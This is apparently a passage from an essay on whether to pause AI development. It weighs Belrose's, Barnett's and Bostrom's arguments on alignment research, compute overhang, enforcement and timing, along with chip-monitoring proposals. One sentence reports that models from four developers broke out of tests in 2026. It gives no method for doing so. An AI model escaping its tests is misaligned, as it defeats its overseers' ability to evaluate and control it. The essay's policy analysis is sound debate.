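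So anyone who prefers later AI because a pause is unlikely has reason to check whether their own plan includes one. If it does, it needs coordination about as much as an immediate pause does, because rivals are very unlikely to stop together at the right moment by chance. Dickens advises people who choose this plan to start preparing for the pause today.

The two camps largely agree on preparation. MacAskill's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, wanted the United States and China to have a monitoring arrangement ready in case they discovered that the next training run could be extremely dangerous. MacAskill agreed and suggested tracking how many chips each country has. He also imagined the two governments taking chips to Switzerland and destroying them together, which he thought might be easier to verify than a promise not to train. Such preparation raises the chance of a later pause without requiring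 anyone to stop now, and it would be useful unless the probability of a pause is already very close to zero.

### Whether a pause would do harm

Opponents of pausing don't have to show that a pause is impossible, because a campaign that raises the probability of a harmful pause does harm. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued in 2023 that an effective global pause was unlikely and that a realistic pause would make things worse.

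Her main concern was alignment research, which progresses when researchers try ideas on real systems, see what goes wrong and correct it. A pause at the level of GPT-4 would have confined them to models that she thought developers could already align quite well. She compared this to the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when alignment researchers had no general-purpose system to study. In her view, they spent that time on theories that turned out to be useless or misleading.

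Researchers in a pause today would have much more to study than they had in 2019. In 2026 models from four developers broke out of tests, and nobody yet knows how to rule out such behaviour in more capable systems. Researchers would have plenty of experiments to run during a pause of a year or two. Belrose's argument is much stronger against a pause of several decades, because researchers would learn what they could from the existing models and then be left with theories they couldn't test. That problem applies fully to Wei Dai's proposal when the subject is alignment, but less when it is consciousness or ethics.

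Belrose also expected a pause to end badly. If the price of computing power kept halving every two and a half years, developers could buy 16 times as much for the same money after ten years. They would use it all as soon as the pause ended, and progress would jump instead of moving in steps small enough for people to correct mistakes. A pause that covered chips and ended gradually would avoid most of this, but she doubted that governments would manage either. She also expected work to move to countries with weaker rules. That is a serious objection to a pause in only some countries, though a weaker one if ChinaTalk is right that Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress.

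Another contributor to the 2023 debate proposed a conditional pause, which would begin only when a model showed a dangerous level of ability in standard tests and would last until the developer showed that the model was safe. Researchers would then have more capable models to study, and no company would have to give up anything immediately. He expected the public and governments to accept this more readily. However, the tests would have to detect the danger in time.

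Matthew Barnett (2023), in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, worried that a pause would never end. He gave a 10–50% chance that society will impose legal restrictions that hold back the spread of advanced AI for more than ten years, with no fixed end date. Governments might ban it outright, keep extending a temporary halt, as Germany did with nuclear power, or write rules so strict that nobody could meet them. He doubted that developers could prove a system had no hidden intentions, even in decades, if the rules required it. The build-up of unused computing power would make governments even more reluctant to lift the ban.

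His estimate concerns laws, so it doesn't measure the default probability. But it suggests a much higher starting probability for a long pause than other forecasts do. If he were right, a campaign could have a large effect, though he would regard much of that effect as harmful.

Barnett's strongest argument is about enforcement. Training gets cheaper every year, so a ban would have to cover more and more people. He imagines an international ban that raises the price of computer hardware by 1,000%, and estimates that hardware progress alone could offset the increase within a decade. He also cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance in computer vision halves about every nine months. At that rate, better algorithms would offset the same increase in less than three years. He concludes that a pause of more than a few decades might require a global police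 state, and that the distrust it created could outlast the pause.

The person who proposed the conditional pause replied that governments could also stop AI research and hardware improvement, which would be much easier than monitoring everyone on Earth as computers became cheaper. That would probably work for a while, since few companies can make advanced chips. But algorithms can improve through small experiments and shared ideas, which are hard to ban in a free society. The reply therefore supports a pause of years more convincingly than one of many decades. This is a problem for Wei Dai, whose formula makes the second decade so valuable, because the policing needed to reach it might itself concentrate power.

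A pause would also delay the benefits of advanced AI, which Barnett expects to make people much richer and to speed up cures for disease and ageing. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient whose condition would otherwise be fatal, since everyone alive will die without some large medical advance. He counts only the interests of people who already exist and finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting.

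Suppose, for illustration, that people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would give them 1,000. Developing it would then increase their expected lifespan even if it had a 95% chance of killing everyone, because 5% of 1,000 years is 50, which is more than 40. But this compares developing superintelligence with never developing it, whereas a pause would only delay it.

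The case for a delay depends on how quickly safety improves. Roughly 0.75% of people die each year. If a superintelligence built now had an 80% chance of success, waiting a year would be worthwhile for people alive today if it raised that chance by more than about 0.6 percentage points. This estimate leaves out the discounting and differences in quality of life that Bostrom includes in his models. Safety research could plausibly produce gains that large for a few years, but they would become harder to achieve as the easier problems were solved. Few people alive today would benefit from a pause of fifty years.

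Bostrom's own conclusion allows for some delay. Under many of the assumptions he tried, the best strategy was to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth" in the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026). He also lists ways a pause could backfire. For example, a military exemption could move the work into secret, or a halt could come so early that people conclude it was pointless. A critic replied that most of these describe failed pauses and don't count against a successful one. That is true, but people who campaign for a pause can't choose whether the one they get will succeed.

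Bostrom's argument depends heavily on counting only existing people. When he introduced *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on a discussion forum, he warned that the paper leaves out other important considerations, including how to minimise extinction risk for the sake of future generations. He has also said he wouldn't argue that counting only existing people is the correct moral view, only that it may be part of one. According to Barnett, Bostrom reached almost the opposite result in an essay two decades earlier, where he counted future people and suggested that a delay of more than 10 million years might be justified if it reduced existential risk by one percentage point. The problems Wei Dai raises mostly affect the distant future or the welfare of AI systems, so they carry little weight if only people alive today count.

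Slowing down may also sacrifice fewer benefits than critics of a permanent ban suppose. Rodriguez and Cox describe a proposal called Plan A, in which the United States and China negotiate a slower approach to superintelligence. Under the plan, economic growth would still roughly double every year, and only 8% of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s. If those projections are even roughly right, people would get many of the benefits that Barnett and Bostrom want during the slowdown itself. But Plan A needs an agreement between two governments, and Bostrom's brief pause before deployment would probably need one too, because a company that waited alone would leave its rivals free to deploy first.
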